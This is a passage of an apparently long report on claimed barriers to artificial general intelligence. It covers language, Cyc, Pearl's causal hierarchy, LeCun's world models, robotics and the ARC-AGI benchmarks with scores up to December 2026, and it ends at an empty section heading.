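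Stuart Russell, who had put language first on a 2019 list of missing breakthroughs, told CNN in May 2023 that he had mostly been sceptical of language models as a route to real intelligence. He now thought they were probably one piece of the jigsaw of general-purpose intelligence, but said nobody knew the shape of the piece because nobody knew what went on inside the models. He also said that fluent prose makes it very hard to judge how intelligent a model is. A sheet of paper with a clever paragraph on it sounds intelligent because it carries information from an intelligent person, and he placed language models somewhere between the paper and a person.

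Someone could defend the old claim by counting memory as part of understanding language. An adult who understands a colleague's email also remembers last month's emails and what came of them. A model that forgets each conversation can't do that without help from its harness, the software that stores its notes and feeds it input, so perhaps it doesn't understand language like an adult. This argument is partly right, but it works equally well for any ability a machine turns out to lack, since people can talk about any such ability and draw on it when they talk. A defender who keeps using it ends up with Shapiro's "complete" system, for which the claim can't be refuted and so predicts nothing.

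### Whether the short step is under way

Bostrom's wording allows a more favourable verdict, which events since 2025 have made more plausible. The models that passed the Turing test in early 2025 were poor at research mathematics. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark that July, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The earlier models could pass for human in conversation with almost none of this mathematical ability, but systems descended from the same kind of model gained it within about eighteen months.

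Developers took models that could already read and write and trained them further on problems with checkable answers, rather than building separate machines for mathematics and programming. Language made this possible because it serves as a common format. A person can state almost any intellectual task in words, and a model can write out its reasoning, call a calculator or run a program, read the result and continue. This common format is a working substitute for the reductions that AI-completeness never had, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will solve every problem a person can state.

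Language seems to have had only one of the two properties that "AI-complete" combined. Researchers solved most of it before they had a general intelligence, which the Jargon File's definition ruled out. But the solution has been unusually easy to extend to other work, whereas Deep Blue could never be taught anything but chess. Bostrom's short step is closer to the idea that a solution would extend to other work, so judging him by the AI-complete label alone is too harsh.

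How short the step is depends on where it started and what remains. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, 72 years after Turing's paper and about four years before December 2026. If AGI arrived before 2030, most people would probably call the step short in time. But it has been expensive, and it has needed training methods that have little to do with understanding language. The evidence from mathematics and programming also comes from the fields where a computer can most easily check the answers. Lasting memory and learning on the job are harder to score, and nobody has shown that more training of the same sort will supply them. If it does, Bostrom's sentence will have been roughly right about language. If they need a quite different kind of system, language understanding will have been a large advance with much still left to do.

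## Common sense, cause and effect, and the physical world

People rarely write down what everybody knows. In 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme counted words in a huge collection of web text and found "murdered" more often than "inhaled". A program that judged how often things happen by those counts would conclude that murder is more common than breathing. Many researchers therefore thought that reading could never give a machine common sense, but they disagreed about what would. The computer scientist Doug Lenat thought people would have to write in the missing knowledge by hand. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, thought machines needed explicit models of cause and effect, which data alone cannot supply. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thought machines would have to watch the world and act in it. Each was claiming that there was a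 barrier to what machines could learn from text or data, and language models have since tested all three claims.

### Cyc

Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, an industry research consortium in Texas, to write common sense down as rules a computer could reason with. Lenat (1995) gives some examples in *CYC*. Nobody eats while asleep. A person's nose is normally visible, and their heart isn't. Half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

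Lenat took this on reluctantly, because he saw no way for a machine to learn such things by reading. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. A program has to know something about police and demonstrators to follow this, and it can't get that knowledge from books until it can read them. Statistics and word frequencies, he wrote, "do not resolve such questions". He planned to enter about a million rules by hand, after which Cyc would know enough to start learning the rest from text in the mid-1990s.

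His staff found rules by looking for what writers leave out. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, which Lenat wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, use the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that the horse is wet, and that the barn would be wet if the sentence had said "roof". An employee would conclude that horses have heads and barns have roofs, extend the first rule to animals in general, and translate both into formal logic. The rule that people love their children, for instance, becomes:

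$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\big(\text{person}(x) \wedge \text{parent}(x,y) \Rightarrow \text{loves}(x,y)\big)$$

Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step, and someone asks Cyc whether that person is smiling. The program assumes the person isn't smiling and combines rules until it finds a contradiction. A daughter is a child, so her parent loves her. A first step is a significant accomplishment, people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and happy people smile. This contradicts the assumption, so Cyc answers yes, and the chain of rules is its explanation.

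Nearly all the rules are true only by default, so the result is a good argument, not a proof. Long arguments are especially unreliable. If each of 100 steps is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, all 100 hold about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). Cyc dealt with this by collecting arguments for and against a conclusion and comparing them.

Speed was a worse problem. A general method for drawing conclusions from so many rules was far too slow, so the team added specialised reasoners. One stored chains of locations in advance so it could look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Cyc was meant to free AI from narrow programs, but it came to depend on these reasoners, and their number grew from 20 in 1989 to more than 1,100 by 2023. By then the general method had timed out on over a million queries in a row, and Lenat admits that the team had quietly switched it off about ten years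 earlier.

Cyc reached its million rules by 1995, after about 100 person-years of work, but it didn't begin teaching itself from books. Staff kept adding rules for almost three more decades. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. Cyc's paying customers included the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Cyc spotting a possible case of insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. Liu argues that ordinary database and expert-system companies sold much the same services. The AI researcher Ken Forbus judged Cyc more favourably. Marcus's *Doug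 Lenat, 1950-2023* (2023) quotes an email in which Forbus calls it the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning can capture significant portions of common sense.

Language models have refuted Lenat's barrier claim. His sentence about the police is the same kind of problem as a Winograd schema, and models learned to solve those from text. They didn't need the knowledge first, because a model that knows very little can still predict some words, and what it learns from doing so helps it predict others. Obvious facts can also be inferred from text that never states them. Hardly anyone writes that people breathe, but many people write about holding their breath or running out of air.

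Lenat and Marcus also made a more modest proposal, which has held up better. They suggested that a language model produce ideas and a logical system check them. DeepMind's AlphaProof worked this way on competition mathematics in 2024, using a proof checker instead of Cyc. Mathematicians can state exactly what follows from what, but nobody has a comparable checker for common-sense conclusions, such as whether a parent is smiling.

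### Pearl's three levels

Pearl's argument is about data in general, and part of it has a mathematical proof. He sorts questions into three levels: association (what to expect given what we have observed), intervention (what would happen if we did something), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different).

Suppose 1,000 people catch a disease, half of them mildly and half severely, and doctors give a drug mainly to the severe cases.

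| Recovered | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 200 of 400 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Everyone | 290 of 500 (58%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |

At the level of association, taking the drug is bad news, because only 58% of those who took it recovered, compared with 70% of the others. But the people who took it were mostly sicker to begin with. To find out what would happen if everyone took it, which Pearl writes as $do(\text{drug})$, we weight the two groups by their share of all patients:

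$$P(\text{recover} \mid do(\text{drug})) = 0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.50 = 0.70$$

The same calculation without the drug gives 0.55, so the drug raises recovery by 15 percentage points. This assumes that severity is the only thing that affects both who gets the drug and who recovers.

We can't tell from the table alone whether this calculation is the right one, because that depends on whether the severity came before the drug or after it. Suppose instead that all the patients started out alike, chance decided who got the drug, and doctors recorded severity a week later. By then the drug had made 80% of cases severe, compared with 20% without it. The numbers in the table are the same, but now the drug does harm, and the right comparison is 58% with 70%.

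Counterfactuals need still more. One example is whether a severely ill patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. In the first story, 50% of severe cases recover with the drug and 30% without. If the drug never harms anyone, everyone who would have recovered without it also recovers with it, so the chance that this patient would have recovered anyway is 30/50, or 60%. If the drug saves some people and harms others, the chance could be as low as zero. Even a perfect experiment on groups of patients can't determine where in that range the answer lies.

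Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, including Thomas Icard, published a general version of this in 2022, proving that data from one level almost never determine the answers at the level above without further assumptions. A classifier described in The Yale Review shows the practical danger. It judged photographs of skin lesions accurately, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors tend to measure the worrying ones. The association was real, but removing the ruler would not change whether the lesion was malignant.

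### Causes learned from text

In 2018 Pearl told Quanta Magazine that the achievements of deep learning amounted to "just curve fitting". A language model that only fits curves to data should be limited to association. But the text it learns from includes reports of experiments, repair manuals, and millions of statements about what causes what, written by people who had often found out by intervening. The proof covers a learner that has only observations of a system, not one that can also read explanations of it, such as the doctor's notes. Pearl accepted much of this in a 2023 interview with Amstat News, where he pointed out that a language model can take causal information from its training text without seeing the underlying data.

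In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time, compared with about 83% for the best earlier programs, which worked from measurements of the variables. It also scored 92% on a set of everyday counterfactual questions. However, when the researchers gave it part of a row from the file of cause-and-effect pairs, it could fill in about 61% of the missing entries from memory, so it probably recalled some of its correct answers about the pairs.

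Matej Zečević and colleagues called such models "causal parrots" the same year. In their view, a model that says altitude affects temperature has picked up a correlation between words that happen to state a causal fact. It can repeat the fact but can't work out a new one. Most people's causal knowledge is also secondhand, since few of us have checked for ourselves that smoking causes cancer. The claim that models can't work out new causal facts is a more serious criticism, and researchers can test it by removing everything a model could have memorised.

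Zhijing Jin and colleagues built two such tests in 2023. CLadder has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions across Pearl's three levels, many of them about invented things, and supplies all the necessary probabilities. GPT-4 got 62% right, and 70% when the prompt took it through the steps of a causal analysis. Guessing would get about 50%. In the other test, Corr2Cause, the model sees only correlations between lettered variables and must work out what follows. Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and there are no hidden causes. Then A and B must both cause C, because if C caused either of them, A and B would be correlated too. GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false conclusions, and random answers scored 20. A smaller model trained on thousands of these problems reached 95, but did much worse when the researchers reworded the problems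 or renamed the variables.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, had improved on this unevenly by 2025. Wentao Sun and colleagues found that one of them, Qwen3-32B, still scored only 33 on Corr2Cause when asked directly, and 48 when told to draw a graph of the relationships first. Kacper Kadziolka and Saber Salehkaleybar got much larger gains from OpenAI and DeepSeek reasoning models by splitting the task into stages. By September 2026, models could solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, and CLadder needs only school arithmetic once the right formula is chosen, so the calculations probably no longer stop the best models. Choosing the formula in a messy real case, where nobody has listed the variables, is a different skill, and a high score on either test would be little evidence of it.

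In his 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, discussed below, LeCun said that a system would need to act in order to learn a causal model. He acknowledged that it might learn by watching others act, but didn't see how to build that into a machine. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues built such a system in 2023. They trained a network only on records of an expert's experiments, and it could then run its own experiments on combinations of variables that weren't tested in those records.

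In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues had language models work out which objects switch on a machine, a game developmental psychologists play with children. The models did well when any one of the right objects was enough, but poorly when the machine needed two together. Adults make the same mistake. The models learned to experiment from human writing and seem to have picked up a human bias too, which is some evidence against the view that they can't get beyond association. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, now routinely use intervention. When a program crashes, they change one line and run it again to see whether it still crashes.

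### LeCun's table

LeCun gave his best-known example in *Yann LeCun*, a January 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT 5000" trained on text was "never gonna learn about this". He agreed with Lenat that people don't write down the obvious, but thought writing it all down by hand was "basically hopeless".

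GPT-4 came out fourteen months later and answered the question correctly. It had almost certainly not learned the answer from the interview, because nearly all its training text dated from before September 2021. LeCun was probably wrong about the text, since people do write about tablecloth tricks, drinks on trains, and lamps left on desks during a move. GPT-4 could also accept images, so it might have learned about tables from pictures, but that explanation is less simple.

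In June 2023, LeCun was still saying, as Citi Newsroom reported, that systems trained only on text have no understanding of the underlying reality of the world, because most human knowledge has nothing to do with language. Whether he was justified in keeping this view after his example failed depends on how much the view relied on the example.

### Marcus and Davis's lists

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of failures by GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, which he had given unfinished passages to continue. When a passage called for what you typically start by dropping matches on logs in a fireplace, the model wrote "ick". When another said that some clothes were at the dry cleaner's, it put them at "my mom's house". Marcus writes in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that LeCun played down such failures at the time, saying they were just about mathematics that nobody had trained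 the machine to do. Marcus replied that the real fault was the lack of a robust model of how events unfold over time. By 2022 LeCun was making a complaint quite similar to Marcus's.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis did the same for GPT-3 in August 2020. In their most famous prompt, you absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice. It looks fine, you have a cold and can't smell it, and you are very thirsty. GPT-3 wrote that you drink it and added, "You are now dead." For another prompt, about getting a wide table through a doorway, it suggested sawing the door in half. They tried 157 prompts and judged a little under half of the answers good.

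Later models quickly fixed most of these failures. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander reran many of the published prompts and found that GPT-3 handled most of the ones GPT-2 had failed, and an improved GPT-3 handled most of the ones the original GPT-3 had failed. GPT-4 had little trouble with the rest. Some of the original failures were partly due to how the models were tested. GPT-3 was trained to continue a text, and a story that dwells on whether a drink looks and smells all right sounds like the start of a poisoning. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued that although a good answer shows that a model knows something, a bad one may result from a poor prompt.

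New failures were still easy to find. xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023) asked GPT-4 how to eat soup without a spoon and gave it two out of four. GPT-4 sensibly suggested drinking the soup or borrowing a spoon, but it also suggested using a fork like a spoon.

### Whether a failed example refutes the thesis

LeCun's thesis is that text contains too little information about the physical world. His prediction about the table also depended on the assumption that no text covers that case, so when GPT-4 answered correctly, he could give up the assumption and keep the thesis. This is logically consistent, but the correct answer is still evidence against the thesis. Suppose a believer in the thesis had been 95% sure that a much larger text model would still fail, which is weaker than LeCun's "never", and a doubter had been only 40% sure. The correct answer then had a 5% chance if the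 believer was right and a 60% chance if the doubter was, so it should cut the odds on the thesis by a factor of 12.

Lists of failures deserve less weight as evidence, both of what models lack and of how much they have improved. Marcus and Davis chose prompts to expose weaknesses, so the failure rate on them is a poor guide to how a model does on ordinary questions. Developers could train on the prompts once they were published, so later success on them is weak evidence of improvement. A fairer test is how hard it is to find new failures of the same kind. Finding them has clearly become harder since 2020, when a critic could fill a page in an afternoon.

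Marcus thinks the pattern matters more than the individual examples. On Christmas Day 2022, before GPT-4 appeared, he predicted that its reasoning about the physical world would still be unreliable and that it couldn't reliably guide a robot. In *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus (2025) says that almost all of his seven predictions still held for every model since. He was right about GPT-4. But "unreliable" has no threshold, so a model could make a hundred times fewer mistakes and Marcus could still say he was right. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) is also sceptical, but it calls the sceptics' arguments, such as the claim that language models lack "a model of the world", mostly a priori and somewhat vague, and doubts that they settle the question.

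MIT's *generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world* describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on New York taxi routes. The network gave nearly perfect directions, but when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by its answers, they found streets that don't exist, some of them running over others at impossible angles. When they closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell from almost 100% to 67%, whereas someone with an accurate map would have found a detour. The network was small and trained only on routes, so these numbers don't carry over to a frontier language model, but the experiment shows that a network can make correct predictions despite having a bad model of the world.

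### LeCun's case in 2026

LeCun left Meta and now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a company he set up to build world models. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) describe a world model as one that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. Predicting the effects of actions is Pearl's second level, intervention. A system with such a model can simulate different actions and choose the ones that lead to its goal. Engineers have steered rockets this way since the 1960s, but they wrote the equations themselves, whereas LeCun wants machines to learn them by watching. In the podcast, he compared a driver beside a cliff, who knows what will happen if the wheel turns right, with a learner that has no world model and must go over the edge thousands of times to find out.

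His technical argument starts from a difference between words and video. A language model can give a probability to each of perhaps 100,000 possible next tokens. A tiny grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has so many possible versions that the number is about 24,000 digits long, and no program can list probabilities for them all. Most of the detail is unpredictable anyway, like the exact movement of leaves in the wind. LeCun therefore trains networks to predict a summary of the next scene. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, an encoder $f$ turns the present scene $x$ and the next scene $y$ into short lists of numbers, and a predictor $g$ tries to get from one to the other given the action $a$:

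$$\text{error} = \lVert g(f(x), a) - f(y) \rVert^2$$

Training reduces this error, which pushes the encoder to ignore the leaves and represent the car. But the error is also zero if $f$ gives the same numbers for every scene, in which case the network has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse, and much of the research goes into preventing it, for example by penalising an encoder whose output varies too little.

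The best public evidence that this works is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It could then pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. That it needed so little robot data supports LeCun's view that a system can learn most of what it needs by watching. But picking up and moving objects requires much less planning than organizing a day's activities.

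Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (August 2025) predicts the actual pictures, an approach LeCun thinks is a mistake. It generates 24 pictures a second in response to a user's movements, and its scenes stay consistent for a few minutes. LeCun could object that a convincing picture may still get the physics wrong, and Genie 3's pictures often do.

LeCun and Manyika list three faults in language models. The models make exact predictions, and the physical world is too unpredictable for that. They have no world model to plan with. And developers can't train them on every question, so an unusual one can make a brilliant system look stupid. LeCun admits that some newer systems search by writing many candidate answers and keeping the best, though he calls this very primitive. His criticism applies best to what he calls a pure LLM, and by 2026 hardly any leading models were pure LLMs. The complaint about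 unusual questions has also weakened now that models prove theorems nobody had proved before.

LeCun has also argued, in talks since 2024, from the amount of data children take in through their eyes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two million bytes of visual data a second. The total is about $10^{14}$ bytes, roughly as much as all the text that the largest language models train on. But much of the visual data is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth grow up with plenty of common sense. They can still touch, hear and move things about, so their example casts more doubt on the importance of sight than on the importance of a body.

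In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that any agent that can reliably reach a wide enough range of goals over many steps must contain a model of its environment, and that researchers could recover the model by studying the agent's choices. If so, LeCun is right that general intelligence needs a world model. But the result holds however the agent was trained, so a language model that became capable enough would have acquired a world model without anybody designing it. LeCun doesn't expect that to happen, and thinks the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs".

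### Moravec's paradox and the robots

In the podcast, LeCun put basic physics first on the list of problems to solve and whatever separates people from other animals at "number 634". Machines have progressed in almost the opposite order, learning to write essays before they could clear a table. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

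Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it, so it feels effortless. Abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent and people do it slowly and badly. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it needs. LeCun gives the example of Go, where top players thought they were two or three stones short of perfect play until AlphaGo's successors showed that they were more like nine or ten.

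Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, went further, arguing in papers such as *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that language and reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could move about and survive in the real world, because evolution had spent most of its time on those abilities. He built robots out of layers of simple behaviour. The lowest layer kept a robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a higher one sent it towards places that looked interesting, overriding the wandering when necessary. The robots had no central map or plan. "The world is its own best model", Brooks wrote, so a robot should look again instead of remembering. LeCun agrees about starting from the physical world, but thinks a machine needs an internal model of it.

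Language models have weakened the case that a body must come first. They learned mathematics, programming and conversation without one, though arguably they borrowed the experience of the people who wrote their training text. They are also useful in robots. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) started as a model trained on web text and pictures. Its developers divided each robot movement into 256 steps and wrote these as tokens, so the model could output "move the arm left" in the same way as a word. They then trained it on recordings of robots at work. RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier model without the web training. This improvement is hard to reconcile with the claim that text teaches nothing about how things behave.

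By late 2026 robots of this kind had reached factories, at least for trials. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, with the parts and the task known in advance. If 96% is the rate per part, a robot handling one part a minute would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift, and someone would have to deal with them.

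General-purpose language models can now control a robot too, but less well. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, chance could shift the result by about ten percentage points either way, and a simulated body is more forgiving than a real one. Marcus said in 2022 that GPT-4 wouldn't reliably guide a robot, and a 61% success rate is still not reliable.

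Physical skill isn't part of AGI as this report defines it, because paralysis doesn't make a mathematician less intelligent. Robots matter here mainly as a test of whether a machine understands the physical world well enough to act in it. Brooks still expects current methods to fall short. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that humanoid robots won't learn to use their hands from video, because a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and video doesn't record what they detect. His claim is easier to check than most claims in this debate, because it would be disproved if a robot trained without touch data learned to do up a shirt button as well as a person can.

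## Solving unfamiliar problems: the ARC tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that no list of abilities, such as language, common sense and physical skill, adds up to general intelligence. In his view, general intelligence depends on how a system copes with problems that neither it nor its developers have met before. To measure this, he published a set of coloured-grid puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI-1). ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 with small video games that come without instructions. AI systems did badly on each version at first but have since scored above 85% on all three.

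### Skill and intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that developers can give a program skill at a known task by writing in the knowledge themselves, as Deep Blue's engineers did with chess, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat the world champions in April 2019 after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI opened it to the public a few days later, some players soon beat it with tactics it had never practised against and couldn't adjust to.

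Chollet therefore proposed to measure how efficiently a system turns experience into skill. With several refinements left out, a system's intelligence over a range of tasks is the average, across the tasks it learns, of:

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task differs from what the system has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, one after three examples and the other after three million. The first is far more intelligent by this measure. Chollet defined these quantities using the length of the shortest program that does a given job. No procedure can find that length for every job, so nobody can calculate a score from the formula. ARC is a practical substitute.

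Chollet tried to limit what a test-taker needs to know, so that the test would compare people with machines fairly. The puzzles rely only on "core knowledge", psychologists' term for ideas that children have very early, such as that objects persist and that some things are inside others. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, and no two have the same rule, so memorised answers don't help.

### One puzzle

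One of the public practice puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 includes this pair of grids. A dot is a black cell, G is green and Y is yellow.

```
Input           Output
. . . . . .     . . . . . .
. . G . . .     . . G . . .
. G . G . .     . G Y G . .
. . G . G .     . . G Y G .
. . . G . .     . . . G . .
. . . . . .     . . . . . .
```

The grids are the same size and the green cells stay where they were, but two black cells have turned yellow. The rule that fits every example in the puzzle is that a black cell turns yellow if every path from it to the edge of the grid, moving up, down, left or right, crosses green. In this example, both yellow cells have green on all four sides, so a reasonable first guess is that any black cell with four green neighbours turns yellow. Other examples show that this is too narrow. In one, the green lines enclose larger areas, and everything inside turns yellow, including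 cells with green on only some sides. Where a green line has a gap, the area behind it stays black.

The test-taker then gets a larger grid with no answer and has to produce the output with every cell correct. Applying the rule is easy for a computer, which can start at the edge, mark every black cell it can reach, and colour the rest. Finding the rule is hard because countless other rules also fit the first pair of grids, such as "colour these two positions yellow". People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version.

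### A prize for new ideas

In June 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a contest with more than $1 million in prizes, including a grand prize for scoring 85% on hidden puzzles. They wanted to find out, "are new ideas needed for AGI?" (ARC Prize, 2024). They thought progress had stalled because every major developer was relying on larger language models trained on more data. The contest was based on a barrier claim, that scaling of this kind would never produce the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

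The table gives the main scores. The December 2026 scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The harness is the software around a model, and the two kinds used for ARC-AGI-3 are explained below.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | near 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | September 2024 | o1-preview | 18% |
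| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7%; 87.5% with more computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3, released version | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard harness; 99.9% provider harness |
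| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard harness; 100% provider harness |

Contest entries run offline on limited hardware, while companies can spend thousands of dollars on a test, so their scores are not directly comparable.

The 2020 winner used brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. The best eligible entry of 2024 scored 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly retrained a language model on each puzzle's examples, along with rotated and recoloured copies of them, before the model answered. On 6 December 2024 the organisers wrote that the test's survival was "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Two weeks later they announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

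OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o3 to reason at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* identifies this as the missing new idea, and adds that models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. If so, the barrier claim was right about scaling alone. But o3 was still a language model, and the same training method was also used for mathematics and programming, so the missing idea was much closer to existing practice than the organisers had suggested when they said progress had stalled.

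High scores on ARC-AGI-1 also turned out to need less intelligence than Chollet had hoped. The brute-force programs of 2020 had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles. Very small networks later did well too. ARC Prize (2025) describes one with 7 million weights that scored 45%, and another with only 76,000 that scored 20% after training only on the puzzle it was solving. Neither could hold a conversation or write a program. Like Deep Blue, they show that a machine can be good at a particular task without having general intelligence.

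### Harder puzzles and bought skill

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle. The released version of o3, run at medium effort, scored 53% on the old test and 3% on the new one. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats any score under 5% as noise. People also found the new test harder and took about ten times as long on each puzzle.

In the 2026 contest, four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open-source language model separately write programs to turn the input grids into the output grids, and run them on the examples. Another stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The examples act as an automatic check, because a program that fails to reproduce them must be wrong.

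Some of the improvement probably came from skill gained by training on similar puzzles, which Chollet designed the test to exclude. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the instructions didn't mention ARC or explain what the numbers in the grids stood for. But the model's reasoning used the standard ARC colour code, including "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", so ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in its training. A developer can go further by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, for millions of rounds. The hidden test puzzles are then new to the model but similar to ones it has practised on. ARC Prize thinks something like this happened, by accident or on purpose, but doesn't know how much it helped.

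*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also objects that each puzzle has a single correct answer and supplies all the information needed to find it, so a system can solve the puzzles without exploring. Outside a test, people usually have to look for the information they need.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, requires exploration. It consists of 135 original games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each level builds on what the player learned earlier. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage. Anyone can play 25 of the games, while the other 110 are hidden, harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

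The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a typical successful first-time player finishes a level in $h$ actions and the machine takes $a$, the machine's score for that level is roughly

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 100%. Taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking is free, however long it takes.

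ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human baseline for each level comes from the median player, or the one just below, among those who completed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs of the public games that the average tester would score 48%.

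Counting actions also covers only part of Chollet's original measure. It measures how much experience a player needs in a new game, but not how much the player already has. A frontier model has trained on trillions of tokens, and an adult has a lifetime of seeing and doing things. Restricting the games to core knowledge is supposed to make these differences irrelevant, but it probably does so only partly.

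### What the models got wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) examines 160 recordings of two leading models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on hidden games, and identifies three common mistakes.

The most frequent failure was identifying what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a picture. By its sixth move, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it, but it never combined the two into a plan. The models also mistook games for ones they knew. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout and chose its moves on that basis. The models also drew the wrong conclusions from success. Opus won the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character.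 It kept the same assumption in the second level, where clicking did not help.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* expected the analysis to support critics who see language models as sophisticated pattern matchers. That was a natural reading, since a system that can only match new things to old ones might well confuse an unfamiliar game with Breakout. In July GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to just 7.8%, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure scandalous.

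### The harness dispute

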